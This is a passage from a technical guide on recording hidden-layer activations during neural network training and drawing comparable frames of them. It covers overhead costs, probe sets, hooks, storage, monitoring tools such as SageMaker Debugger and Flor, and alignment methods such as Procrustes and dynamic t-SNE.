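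Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They found that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour are retrospective, including those with lead times in language models. They argue that warning signals need to be shown to work on runs whose outcome is still unknown. They also caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

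The measures used in a live view therefore often come from post-hoc work. A team training a new kind of network can save many checkpoints on the first run and study them afterwards to find out which change inside the network came before the behaviour it cares about. It can then watch for that change during the next run of the same kind, with the threshold and the response written down beforehand. Vanishing gradients, filters that never respond and pairs of duplicate filters look much the same in many networks, so a developer can watch for them from the first run without this preparation.

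### A worked budget

Suppose that a training run lasts 20 days and costs $2,000 an hour, or $960,000 in all. A live view reveals a fault two days before the developers would otherwise have noticed it, and the training done in those two days would have been useless. Stopping early saves 48 hours, or $96,000. Recording and drawing add 1% to the cost of the run, which is $9,600. Each false alarm costs $12,000, the price of six idle hours while someone investigates. These figures are only an illustration, but the calculation works with any others:

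expected net benefit = p × S − O − n × F,

where p is the probability that the run develops a fault that the view would reveal, S is the saving if it does, O is the overhead, n is the number of false alarms and F is the cost of each.

| Chance of a fault | False alarms | Expected saving | Overhead and false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $96,000 | $9,600 | $86,400 |
| 100% | 2 | $96,000 | $33,600 | $62,400 |
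| 20% | 0 | $19,200 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| 20% | 1 | $19,200 | $21,600 | −$2,400 |
| 20% | 2 | $19,200 | $33,600 | −$14,400 |

If a fault is certain, a live view still has a net benefit after seven false alarms, but if the chance of a fault is 20%, a single false alarm turns the benefit into a loss. The view breaks even at a 10% chance of a fault with no false alarms, and at 22.5% with one. If the view catches only half of all faults, both percentages double. Published examples tend to describe runs in which there was something to see, so they are closer to the top rows of the table.

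A price of $2,000 an hour is realistic for a medium-sized run. In mid-October 2026, an H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for training, rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At these prices, $2,000 an hour rents roughly 570 to 730 H100s. The newer B200 had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the same money rents about 210. The overhead figure is also plausible. A separate machine with eight H100s could draw the frames without slowing the main job, and would cost about $10,500 for 20 days at the transaction price.

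The result depends heavily on how long the fault would otherwise go unnoticed. A live view of the hidden representations saves nothing when the loss jumps suddenly, because any dashboard shows that within minutes. A network might instead start on day 5 to rely on which hospital a scan came from, while its loss continues to fall normally. If the view reveals this on day 6 and the developers would otherwise have discovered it in the final tests on day 20, it saves 14 days, or $672,000. Even if the chance of catching the fault this early is only 20%, the expected saving is $134,400, enough to cover the overhead and ten false alarms.

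The calculation leaves out the time needed to build the view, which a team can spread over many runs. It also leaves out every harm except wasted computing, an omission that matters for dangerous capabilities. Barez and colleagues point out that a capability can appear after a small amount of further training, so tests on an earlier checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model. A team with that concern may reasonably pay for a live measure that costs more than it saves on average, provided the team knows which measure to watch.

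The savings also depend on somebody acting promptly. If a frame that calls for action appears on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday morning, the two days are not saved.

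## Recording activations from a running job

A training job computes activations at every step and soon discards them, so drawing a frame requires saving a copy of some of them. The copying is mostly routine engineering, but choosing what to copy takes more thought, because a poor choice of inputs or layer spoils the whole series of frames and can't be corrected later without saved checkpoints.

### Choosing the probe set

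Activations from the training batches take the least extra compute to record, since the network computes them anyway. But the inputs change from batch to batch, so these recordings are suitable only for averages, such as the share of neurons that never respond. Frames need a fixed probe set, which requires its own forward pass.

That pass costs little if the probe set is small. As a rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computing as a forward pass alone, because the program also has to work out how each weight affects the loss. Passing n probe inputs through the network every k steps, in a run with batch size B, therefore adds roughly

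n / (3 × k × B)

to the cost of the run. The digit network of Rauber and colleagues sees 60,000 images in an epoch, so a pass with 2,000 probe images after each epoch adds 2,000/180,000, or 1.1%. If a developer had 50,000 training images and passed all of them through the network again after every epoch, the run would cost a third more.

Most of the probe set should be data that the network never trains on, because a network can separate its training examples by memorising them. The set should also include extra examples of whatever the developers are worried about, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If 10% of the probe images from one class land in the wrong cluster, the true share among all such images is probably within about 4 percentage points of that figure when there are 200 probe images, and within about 13 points when there are 20. A random sample of 2,000 would include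 only about 20 scans from a small hospital that supplies 1% of the data, so a developer who suspects a problem with that hospital has to add more of its scans.

The probe set must not change once the run has started. If someone replaces 500 easy images with 500 hard ones at epoch 40, the clusters blur and the network appears to have got worse. Vertebrae's *representation monitoring*, the guide to a Python library that scores representations during training, advises users to keep the same samples, labels, settings and random seeds throughout. The library enforces part of this rule by stopping with an error if a user resumes a stored series with a different dataset or measurement protocol, and it leaves the old records untouched. It also recomputes every representation from scratch, because a program that looked up stored results by input would return activations from an earlier epoch, and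 the network would appear to have stopped learning.

A developer who discovers partway through training that the probe set lacks something important can keep the old set and start a second series with a new one. Saved checkpoints can supply the earlier part of the new series. Probe sets can also change by accident. Programs that load training images often shuffle, crop and flip them at random, so a probe set loaded the same way will differ each time. Storing a fixed identifier with each row of activations at least reveals the shuffling.

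Dropout does similar damage inside the network. This training technique sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron. If it stays on during recording, the same image gives different representations with identical weights. An activation a then has a variance of a²p/(1 − p), and the difference between two independent passes has twice that, so the expected squared distance between two recordings of one image is

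2p/(1 − p) × (length of the undisturbed representation)².

At p = 0.5, the distance between the two recordings is typically about 1.4 times the representation's length, the same as between two representations of that length at right angles to each other. Even at p = 0.1, the distance is almost half the representation's length. Frames drawn from such recordings flicker from epoch to epoch for reasons unrelated to learning.

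Deep-learning frameworks have an evaluation mode that turns dropout off. It also stops updates to the running averages in batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations and keeps averages of them for later use. In training mode, the probe images would change those averages and so alter the network. After the probe pass, the program has to switch back to training mode, or the rest of the run will continue without dropout.

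Researchers can catch most of these mistakes before the run begins by passing the probe set through the network twice, with no training step in between, and comparing the results. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of the hidden states of language models, required each model to pass a set of tests, including a determinism check, before any experiment.

### Layer, position, precision and frequency

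The last hidden layer is the usual choice for seeing whether a network separates its classes, because the output depends directly on it. It is less useful for finding out what else the network has learned. For example, a middle layer may encode which hospital a scan came from even if little of that information reaches the last layer. In the first run of a new kind of network, it is sensible to record four or five layers spread over its depth, then in later runs record only those whose changes were informative.

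A transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, has several points where activations can be recorded. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that records the outputs of three components: the attention mechanism, the small network that follows it (the MLP), and the whole block. The block's output, called the residual stream, is the best default because it combines the block's own contribution with everything passed on from earlier blocks.

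A language model produces a separate representation for every token, so the developer has to choose which ones to record. In most current models, a token's representation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole prompt. It also reflects what the model is about to write next, which may not be what the developer wants to see. Averaging over all tokens gives a steadier result but dilutes anything that depends on a single word. Both methods fail if the program doesn't exclude padding, the filler tokens that make all the prompts in a batch equally long, because the last token may be filler and the average may consist mostly of it. The developer can instead let the model write an answer and record the answer's tokens, but the answer changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the inputs are no longer fixed. Supplying the same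 written answer every time avoids this.

A convolutional layer with 512 filters may produce a 7-by-7 grid of responses for each filter, or 25,088 numbers per image. Averaging each grid leaves 512 numbers but discards where in the image each pattern occurred. The averages are normally enough to show which images the network represents similarly.

Numerical precision is the easiest of these decisions. Each number takes four bytes in float32, the standard format, and two in float16 or bfloat16. Large models mostly compute in bfloat16 already, so storing their activations in that format loses nothing. Converting them to float16 can turn large values into infinity, because the format's largest finite number is 65,504 and anything much larger overflows. Calculations on the stored numbers should use float32. For example, a running total of ones in bfloat16 stops increasing at 256, because the format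 cannot represent 257 and rounds it back down.

How often to record depends on how fast the network changes. Once per epoch works for a run of 100 epochs but not for a large language model, which may see most of its data only once. Networks tend to change fastest at the start. In the digit network that Pezzotti and colleagues examined, half the filters in the first layer were already redundant after 100 steps. Recording before the first step, then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, covers this early phase with about a dozen extra recordings. After a few thousand steps, the schedule can switch to regular intervals, which should be a small fraction of the time in which someone could still usefully respond to a fault. If a fault does little harm in its first six hours, recording every hour is enough.

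### How much data this produces

The volume is a simple product of inputs, positions, layers, numbers per representation and bytes per number.

| What the developer records | Calculation | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 digit images, one layer | 2,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes | 8 MB an epoch, 800 MB over 100 epochs |
| 50,000 images, one averaged layer | 50,000 × 512 × 4 bytes | 102 MB an epoch, 20.5 GB over 200 epochs |
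| The same images with the full 7-by-7 grids | 50,000 × 25,088 × 4 bytes | 5 GB an epoch, 1 TB over 200 epochs |
| 115 prompts, one token position, one layer | 115 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | Under 1 MB a checkpoint |
| Every token of a trillion-token run, 80 layers | 10¹² × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | About 1.3 exabytes |

The 115 prompts correspond to a monitor for fine-tuning described later. A model with representations of 4,096 numbers typically has about 8 billion weights, and its checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes. The activations recorded for the 115 prompts are about 17,000 times smaller. A team that can save a checkpoint only once a day can therefore still record activations for its probe set every few minutes, although it can't later switch to a different layer for the steps between checkpoints.

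Almost no one could store as much data as the last row of the table requires. Each token produces 1.3 megabytes of activations, and a 90-day run would have to store about 170 gigabytes every second. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly a twelfth of that run's total, to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for interpreting its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind believes Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of its kind by an AI laboratory.

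Smaller studies can also run into the limit. *Confidence Without Cause* estimated that storing every layer at only two positions in each prompt, for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, would take up to 1.57 terabytes. The study therefore extracted activations from one set of locations at a time. The other way to save space is to store only summaries, such as the mean and spread of each layer's activations. Deeplearning4j's *Visualization* guide describes a browser dashboard that plots these summaries over time, and they are sufficient for detecting activations that vanish or explode. They can't be turned back into a scatter plot, however, so it is safer to store the full representations of a small probe set and thin them before drawing.

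### Getting the numbers out

The standard tool is a forward hook, a function that the framework calls whenever a chosen layer has produced its output. In PyTorch, the most widely used framework for research, recording with a hook takes these steps:

1. The developer finds the layer by its name and attaches the hook to it.
2. The program switches the network to evaluation mode, turns off the bookkeeping for gradients, and passes the probe set through.
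3. Each time the layer finishes a batch, the hook receives the output, selects the token positions or averages the grid, and makes a copy. A mere reference isn't enough, because a later operation may overwrite the original.
4. The program stores the copies with the step number and the identifiers of the inputs.
5. It removes the hook and switches back to training mode.

Leaving the hook in place during ordinary training steps can cause two more problems. If the hook stores outputs without detaching them from the graph used to compute gradients, memory fills up within a few steps. The hook may also run twice per step, because many large jobs save memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and recomputing them for the gradients. This technique is called activation checkpointing and is unrelated to saved copies of the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*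 (2026) describes hooks that detect the second computation and don't record it, so each activation is counted once. A probe pass without gradients avoids the second computation.

Copying activations to main memory can slow the job more than computing them does. The main program, which runs on the CPU, adds operations to a queue while the GPU works through it. A plain copy command makes the main program wait until the GPU has finished the earlier operations in the queue and copied the data. The main program adds no new operations while it waits, so the GPU may go idle.

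*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMI-Lib, a library that avoids the wait. At each recording point, the GPU copies the activations into a ring buffer and continues immediately. The ring buffer is a reserved part of the GPU's own memory that is reused from the beginning when writing reaches the end. A background thread on the main processor checks for finished entries and transfers them in batches to pinned memory, a region of main memory that the operating system will not move, so the GPU's copying hardware can write to it directly. Another thread then moves the data to ordinary memory, attaches labels such as the layer and the token range, and sends it to a database.

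With seven recording points in every layer, DMI-Lib slowed text generation by 0.4% to 6.8%, depending on the model and batch size. Ordinary PyTorch hooks that delivered the same data slowed it by 34.0% to 59.8%. Yu and colleagues measured this on finished models that were answering prompts, so the figures don't transfer directly to training. Their closest test to training is one in which the model only reads prompts, because it processes many tokens at once. In that test, a small set of hooks added an overhead of 12.9% to 31.6%. All 325 hooks together, which included the large tables of attention between tokens, added 575% to 726%, because the GPU produced data faster than its connection to main memory could carry it. A larger buffer only delayed the backlog, after which the user has to choose between slowing the model down and dropping some of the data.

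Most live views don't need any of these techniques. If a probe pass adds 1.1% to a run's time and slow hooks make that pass 60% longer, the added time rises to about 1.8%. Asynchronous copying matters for continuously recording activations from the training batches.

Recording activations can also change their values. Compilers speed up a network by merging neighbouring operations, and a recording point between two of them can force the GPU to write out an intermediate result, rounded to bfloat16, that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, Yu and colleagues found that most recording points left the output identical to the last bit. Recording the attention mechanism's queries and keys changed the output, but not when the model ran in float32. Such differences are far too small to see in a picture, but a run with hooks in its training steps may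 not exactly reproduce a run without them.

### A separate process that reads checkpoints

A developer who doesn't want to change the training program can record activations with a second program. The training job saves checkpoints to shared storage as usual. The second program checks the folder every minute or so, loads each new checkpoint into its own copy of the network, passes the probe set through and stores the activations. If the second program crashes, training continues, and it can't leave the training network in the wrong mode or disturb the training job's random numbers.

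A second program that reads checkpoints can only record activations when there is a checkpoint, and it needs enough hardware to hold the whole model. Larger models also take longer to save and load. A checkpoint of 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so at 2 gigabytes a second the training job needs 70 seconds to write it and the second program needs another 70 to read it. This delay is not a problem if the view is updated hourly. The most common fault is that the second program opens a file before the training job has finished writing it. The training job can prevent this by saving under a temporary name and renaming the file at the end.

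I think this arrangement is usually the best one for a team setting up its first live view. It is slower than a hook inside the job, but a mistake in it causes only a missing frame.

### When the model occupies many GPUs

Large jobs divide the work among GPUs in several ways, often all at once, and each affects where the activations are. In data parallelism, every GPU has a complete copy of the network and trains on different inputs. Splitting the probe set among the GPUs is faster than running it all on one while the others wait, but the program must put the rows back in order afterwards. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, so only some of them hold the layer of interest. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs divide a single layer, and each may hold only a slice of the representation. For example, eight GPUs might each hold 512 of a representation's 4,096 numbers.

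Some frameworks also spread the stored weights over all GPUs and assemble each layer just before using it, so every GPU has to take part in the probe pass. If one GPU starts the pass alone, it waits forever for weights the others never send, and the job hangs. These frameworks wrap the network in extra code, which the recording code has to unwrap to find the right layer by name.

DMI-Lib can record from a model divided across GPUs without extra communication between them. Each GPU records its own slices and tags them with its position in the arrangement, and whoever reads the data later uses the tags to join the slices. On a model with 14 billion weights running on several GPUs, recording this way slowed text generation by 1.7% to 3.3%.

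Joining the slices in the wrong order gives a table that still looks plausible. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding errors in distributed training, uses a method that could catch this mistake. It records tensors (arrays of numbers such as weights, gradients or activations) from the distributed job, merges the slices into full tensors, and compares these with a trusted reference version of the same computation. It also reports a conflict if copies that should be identical across GPUs differ, which may mean that the program has left out a step that synchronises them. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so small deviations are normal, and *TTrace* uses thresholds to tell them apart from real errors. A developer can use the same method to check a live view before the real run begins, by running a few probe inputs through a small version of the model, first on one GPU and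 then on several, and comparing the recorded activations.

### TensorWatch, SageMaker Debugger and Flor

Three systems from 2019 to 2021 show what a developer gains and gives up by deciding early or late what to record.

TensorWatch lets developers decide what to record while the run is in progress. Shah, Fernandez and Drucker (2019), in *A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training*, wanted to end the repeated restarts that waste a lot of developers' time. Without TensorWatch, a developer who wants to see the gradients when the loss stops falling has to stop the job, add a line of code and start again. After seeing the gradients, the developer may want to look at the weights, which requires another restart.

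In TensorWatch, the training program contains a small agent. The program notifies the agent of events, such as the end of a batch or an epoch, and gives it access to variables that the developer has listed in advance. The developer can query the agent at any time from a notebook on another machine, for example to get the average absolute gradient in each layer at the end of each epoch. Each time the event occurs, the agent evaluates the query inside the job and sends only the result to the notebook, which adds it to a chart. The developer can also send commands that change the run, such as a new learning rate.

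Shah and colleagues say that there is "almost no performance penalty" when nobody has made a query, but they don't report any measurements of the overhead, either idle or under load. The overhead depends on the query, because the agent does its calculations within the training process. Computing an average takes little computation, but producing a t-SNE plot at every batch would slow training drastically. The system also doesn't keep past data unless the user chooses to store a stream, so someone who thinks of a question at epoch 50 only gets answers from epoch 50 onwards.

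Amazon's SageMaker Debugger makes the decision before the run and stores the results. As Rauschmayr, Kumar and colleagues, in *Amazon SageMaker Debugger* (2021), describe it, the user names the tensors to save and an interval, such as the outputs of all activation functions every 500 steps. Hooks write them to disk, and a background service uploads them to cloud storage. Separate machines read the stored tensors and apply rules to them, for example that too many neurons output only zeros, and a rule that finds a fault can stop the job. Because the analysis runs elsewhere, a heavy calculation doesn't slow training. Saving the data does:

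| Network | Tensors saved every 10 steps | Running time compared with no saving |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, one GPU | All | 1.9 times |
| ResNet18, one GPU | Weights only | 1.1 times |
| ResNet50, four GPUs | All | 2.5 times |
| ResNet50, four GPUs | Weights only | 1.6 times |
| BERT large, one GPU | Weights only | Under 1.5 times |

Training the image networks ResNet18 and ResNet50 took less than 1.2 times as long when all tensors were saved at intervals of more than 200 steps. Those tensors include every weight and gradient as well as the activations, which is far more than a live view needs. Saving only the inputs and outputs of ResNet18 had a minimal effect on training speed.

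By default, the tensors come from whatever batch is passing through the network, so they suit rules better than frames. But the Debugger can keep validation tensors separate from training tensors, and a validation set that always arrives in the same order works as a probe set. One customer used the system to watch an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, as it trained. The company had noticed that the reconstructions were often blurry even though the loss had settled. Live plots of the compressed representations, including t-SNE plots, exposed the problem much earlier, and the recorded activations showed that most neurons in the narrowest layer were inactive. After the company changed the design and searched many configurations, the final model was 45% smaller. This is the vendor's account of a single customer, without a comparison group, but it describes a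 fault that the loss did not reveal.

With Flor, developers can wait until after a run to decide what to record. Garcia, Liu and colleagues observe in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (2021) that most runs are uneventful and nobody looks at detailed records of them. Their system therefore logs only the loss and accuracy and saves checkpoints in the background. If something looks odd later, the developer adds a logging statement to the old code, and Flor replays the run to produce the output the statement would have given.

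The speed of the replay depends on where the new statement goes. A training program has an outer loop over epochs and an inner loop over batches. If the statement is in the outer loop, Flor skips the inner loop and loads the weights that it produced. These replays were 7 to 1,123 times faster than running the training again. If the statement is in the inner loop, Flor has to repeat the training and can save time only by splitting the epochs across GPUs. With 200 epochs and 16 GPUs, at least one GPU has to repeat 13 epochs, so the replay can be at most 200/13, or 15.4, times faster.

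This distinction favours probe sets. Flor can quickly recover a probe set's activations at the end of an epoch because doing so requires only the weights at that moment. The activations of the training batches exist only in the inner loop, so recovering them requires training again.

Saving checkpoints in the background slowed the eight test jobs by 1.74% on average, compared with 4.76% when training paused for each save. Most of the pause is spent converting the data to a form that can be written to disk, which took 4.3 times as long as the writing. Flor therefore makes a near-instant copy of the running process, and the copy converts and writes the data while the original continues training. This also reduced the delay from heavy logging. Recording histograms of activations, weights and gradients four times per epoch made a small image network's training run 180% longer without background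 logging and 26% longer with it.

Fine-tuning is harder, because the model is large and the epochs are short. Without a limit, checkpoints added 91% to one fine-tuning job and 28% to another. Flor keeps the cost below a limit ε chosen by the user, here 6.67%, by saving a checkpoint only if

(k + 1) × M < ε × n × C,

where M is the time to save one, C the time to compute an epoch, n the number of epochs so far and k the number of checkpoints so far. If an epoch takes 60 seconds and a checkpoint 30, Flor saves one roughly every eight epochs. (A further condition makes sure that a replay will be worth the trouble.) None of the eight jobs exceeded the limit. After a replay, Flor compares the new loss and accuracy figures with the original ones and warns the user if they differ, since that would mean the replay had not reproduced the run. A successor, FlorDB, presented in *Multiversion Hindsight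 Logging for Continuous Training* (2023), extends the method to many versions of the same project.

| | TensorWatch | SageMaker Debugger | Flor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user decides what to look at | During the run | Before the run | After the run |
| Can the user see earlier steps? | Only if someone stored the stream | Yes, for saved tensors | Yes, by recomputing |
| Can the user act during the run? | Yes | Yes, also automatically | No |
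| Measured cost | None reported | 1.1 to 2.5 times the running time at 10-step intervals, under 1.2 times above 200 steps | 1.74% on average |

These designs work well together. A developer can record activations on a small probe set at fixed intervals, as with the Debugger, and save checkpoints in the background, as with Flor. If a frame looks surprising, the developer can use the checkpoints to examine other layers and try other inputs. I would add an agent like TensorWatch's only for short experimental runs, where a badly written query can't delay an expensive job.

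### Large distributed runs in 2025 and 2026

Developers of the largest models record many internal quantities during training, but mostly as single numbers. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), monitoring still relies largely on overall symptoms such as a collapse of the loss. Many training systems also track the size of the gradients and weights. Frontier runs add the largest attention score before normalisation and attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. For models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, they may add a measure of similarity in the router that makes the assignment. These measurements are used to keep training stable and don't show which inputs the model treats as similar.

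MindStudio's *Lightweight Training Status Monitoring Tool* is a good example of the current approach. It works with Megatron and DeepSpeed, two common frameworks for distributed training, and stores summaries of each tensor, such as its minimum, maximum, mean and norm. For a model with 20 billion weights, monitoring all the weight gradients adds less than 1% to both running time and memory, and the documentation recommends leaving it on for long periods. Monitoring activations adds more overhead. The documentation gives no figure for this, but advises users to monitor activations only when necessary, or to select just some of them. A user can turn the monitoring on partway through a run by editing a configuration file. Recording begins at the next step and stops automatically after a set number of recordings.

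MegaScope comes closer to a live view of representations. It is part of *MegatronApp* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025), an open-source set of additions to the Megatron framework. The user registers a layer, a token and a quantity to observe, and the system captures the tensors on demand, stores them asynchronously and compresses them to statistics such as the maximum, the mean and the share of zeros. It can also show a PCA plot of token representations from a chosen layer. Zhao and colleagues describe the overhead as low but publish no measurements of it, and their illustrations show a model generating text from a prompt, not a series of frames from a training run.

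Turning on detailed recording only when something looks wrong saves storage, but it leaves no record of the earlier activations. For a run on this scale, activations from a few hundred probe prompts at a handful of layers take up only megabytes per recording, so there is little reason not to record them from the first step and save the larger tensors only when a problem appears.

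## Making successive pictures comparable

Movement between successive frames often doesn't mean that the network has changed, although viewers naturally read it that way. Every point can jump to a new position while the network still treats the same images as alike. Several methods prevent this, but most can also hide real changes, and some can't be used for a live view because they need checkpoints from later in the run.

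### Movement without change

Suppose that a layer has just two neurons and that the probe set consists of four images. A and B show 4s, and C and D show 9s. At epoch 10, measured from their average, the representations form a rectangle:

A = (2, 1), B = (2, −1), C = (−2, 1), D = (−2, −1).

By epoch 11, training has turned the rectangle by 90 degrees:

A = (−1, 2), B = (1, 2), C = (−1, −2), D = (1, −2).

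Each point has moved about 3.2, more than the distance of 2 between the two 4s. But all six distances between the images are unchanged, and if the next layer's weights have rotated by the same angle, the network also gives the same answers. Real representations rarely rotate this neatly, but part of the movement between two checkpoints can be rotation, which doesn't show whether the network separates 4s from 9s.

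PCA can make the points move even when the representations don't change. In the first rectangle, the direction of greatest spread is horizontal, but an axis pointing left describes it as well as one pointing right, and the software may switch between them from one frame to the next. If the axis flips, A swaps with C and B swaps with D, so the 4s and the 9s appear to have changed places.

A small real change can have a similar effect. Suppose the corners move from (±1.1, ±1) to (±1, ±1.1) in one epoch. Each representation has moved by only 0.14, but the greatest spread is now vertical, so PCA makes the vertical direction its first axis. B then jumps from the bottom right of the plot to the top left, a distance of 3.0. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, observed such reflections when they applied PCA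 separately to each step of changing data, and apparent rotations when the main directions shifted.

t-SNE and UMAP are less predictable still, because each run arranges the clusters afresh. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, demonstrated this with 2,000 artificial points in ten clusters. At each step, every point moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the centre of its cluster, so the clusters tighten and nothing else happens. In separate t-SNE plots of the steps, the clusters kept changing places, although every plot began from the same initial layout. Turning or shifting the plots could not bring them into line.

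The same thing happens with real networks. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, trained a digit classifier that began to stabilise at epoch 30. The t-SNE and UMAP plots still changed considerably between epochs 30, 31 and 32, and they kept changing like this until training ended at epoch 99.

Plotting software can also hide changes in scale if it rescales the axes for every frame. If all the distances in a representation double, the picture stays the same. The developer should use the same axis limits for every frame.

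### A basis fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to use the same two directions for every frame. If Xₜ is the table of representations at checkpoint t, with one row per image, the frame is

Yₜ = Xₜ P,

where P has two columns and never changes. As long as the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, a point can't move further on the page than its representation has moved.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to the ten outputs of their digit classifier. Its loss curve flattened and then dropped again around epochs 14 and 21. The network had learned most digits early, but it did not recognise 1s until epoch 14 or 7s until epoch 21. In a suitable fixed projection, a viewer can easily see the 1s and the 7s move to their proper places at those epochs. These changes were hard to find in t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same epochs because all the points moved, not just the 1s or the 7s. A chart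 of the loss for each class also showed the changes, but a researcher would first have to think of separating the loss by class.

Choosing the directions is easy for the output layer, where each number corresponds to a class. An image to which the network assigns equal probability of being a sandal or a sneaker appears halfway between the positions for those two classes. Developers who don't know what to look for can use the Grand Tour, an animation that slowly rotates the data so that every possible view eventually appears. This is practical for ten outputs, but a hidden layer with 512 neurons has too many views to watch, and its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

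For a hidden layer, the developer can instead run PCA on one checkpoint and use the same two directions for the rest of the run. The untrained network is a poor choice because the directions that will later separate the classes may not stand out yet. A checkpoint from after the first rapid phase of training is better, and the developer can redraw the earlier frames from stored activations. Even this basis may become outdated, and a fall in the share of the total spread that the two directions capture is a useful warning. If the developer then replaces the basis, drawing one checkpoint in both the old and new bases helps prevent viewers from mistaking the change of basis for a change in the network.

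Running PCA on the activations from all checkpoints together avoids the choice. Vernier and colleagues compared nine methods on ten changing datasets and found that autoencoders trained on all the steps and this version of PCA best balanced stability between frames with faithfulness to the data. But neither can produce the first frame until the last checkpoint is available, so both work only for replaying saved checkpoints.

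### Rotating each frame onto the previous one

A fixed basis doesn't help with the rectangle that turned by 90 degrees, because the fixed axes show the turn as movement. Procrustes alignment removes it. The program looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings the new frame Yₜ as close as possible to the previous frame Yₜ₋₁, after moving both so that their averages are at zero. It minimises

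‖Yₜ R − Yₜ₋₁‖²,

the sum of the squared distances between each point's new and old positions. The solution comes from a standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition:

Yₜᵀ Yₜ₋₁ = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ.

For the four images, the product on the left has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), so R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Applying R to the new position of A, (−1, 2), gives (2, 1), which is where A was at epoch 10. The other three points also return to their old positions. Since R may be a reflection, the formula also undoes the flipped axis and the swapped axes of PCA. Some versions also rescale the frame, but a live view is better without rescaling, because growth in the distances may be real.

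The calculation takes almost no time and needs only the previous frame, so it can be used during training. Vernier, Comba and Telea (2021), in *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections*, describe how Fujiwara and others used it to steady a form of PCA that takes in data step by step. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) uses alignment in an interactive display to compare the representations of different layers, and even of two different architectures.

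Procrustes alignment moves the whole frame rigidly, so it can't correct t-SNE plots in which the clusters have changed places. It can also spread a local change over the whole frame. If 200 of 2,000 images move a distance d to the right, the average moves by d/10, so centring shifts the other 1,800 images d/10 to the left, and the rotation may turn them slightly. A developer who notices this can compute the alignment using only images whose neighbours have stayed the same, then apply it to all of them.

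### Carrying a layout forward

A program can start each t-SNE or UMAP run from the positions in the previous frame, so that clusters tend to stay where they were. This method also needs only earlier frames. Rauber and colleagues found a serious flaw in it by running t-SNE on the same data 100 times. The data were the last hidden layer's representations of 2,000 digit images after one epoch of training, with 512 numbers per image. Each run started from the previous run's layout and adjusted it for another 1,000 rounds. The layout changed considerably between the first frame and the fiftieth, and kept changing slowly after that, because t-SNE had not finished arranging the points. A viewer would have mistaken this movement for learning, even though the network's weights were fixed. Anyone setting up a live view can repeat this test by drawing one checkpoint several times in a row.

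The old layout can also hide a real change. t-SNE pulls a point only weakly towards its proper neighbours when they are far away on the page, so the point may stay where it started.

Dynamic t-SNE, the method that Rauber and colleagues propose instead, makes the preference for steady frames explicit. It minimises

C = Σₜ C[t] + (λ / 2N) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖pᵢ[t] − pᵢ[t+1]‖².

C[t] is the ordinary t-SNE loss for frame t, pᵢ[t] is the position of point i in that frame, and N is the number of points. λ sets how strongly movement is penalised. At λ = 0, the frames are independent, and larger values pull each point towards the midpoint between its positions in the frames before and after. The penalty deliberately doesn't depend on how far the representation itself has moved. If it did, a rotation like that of the four images would allow a large movement on the page, even though the distances between the images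 hadn't changed.

On the artificial clusters, λ = 0.1 kept each cluster in roughly the same place while it tightened. Rauber and colleagues also applied the method to a network that recognises photographed digits, again with 2,000 test images and a last hidden layer of 512 neurons. Without the penalty, the layouts for epochs 24 and 25 differed visibly, but with λ = 0.1 the frames changed smoothly. The frame for the untrained network still looked quite unlike the later ones, so this setting did not hide the largest change of the run.

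Because each frame depends on the one after it, dynamic t-SNE can't draw the current epoch until it has the next. Rauber and colleagues note that clear separation between clusters in later frames can also induce separation in earlier ones. A one-sided version that kept the previous frame fixed and penalised departures from it could run live. Dynamic t-SNE has had mixed results outside the original tests. In Vernier and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, it was sensitive to its settings, showed none of the structure in two of the ten datasets, and was slightly less steady than a single t-SNE layout of all the steps combined. A drawback of the combined layout is that 100 epochs of 2,000 images produce 10,000 times as many pairs of points as one epoch does.

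Aligned-UMAP applies the same idea to UMAP. It optimises the layouts for all epochs at once, with a constraint that keeps each input close to its positions in the neighbouring epochs. *NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a browser tool built on Aligned-UMAP. It shows how the image network ResNet-50 represents 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It can display 40,000 points at once, one for each image in each of four blocks of layers. A slider moves through the epochs, and pointing at an image in one block highlights it in the others.

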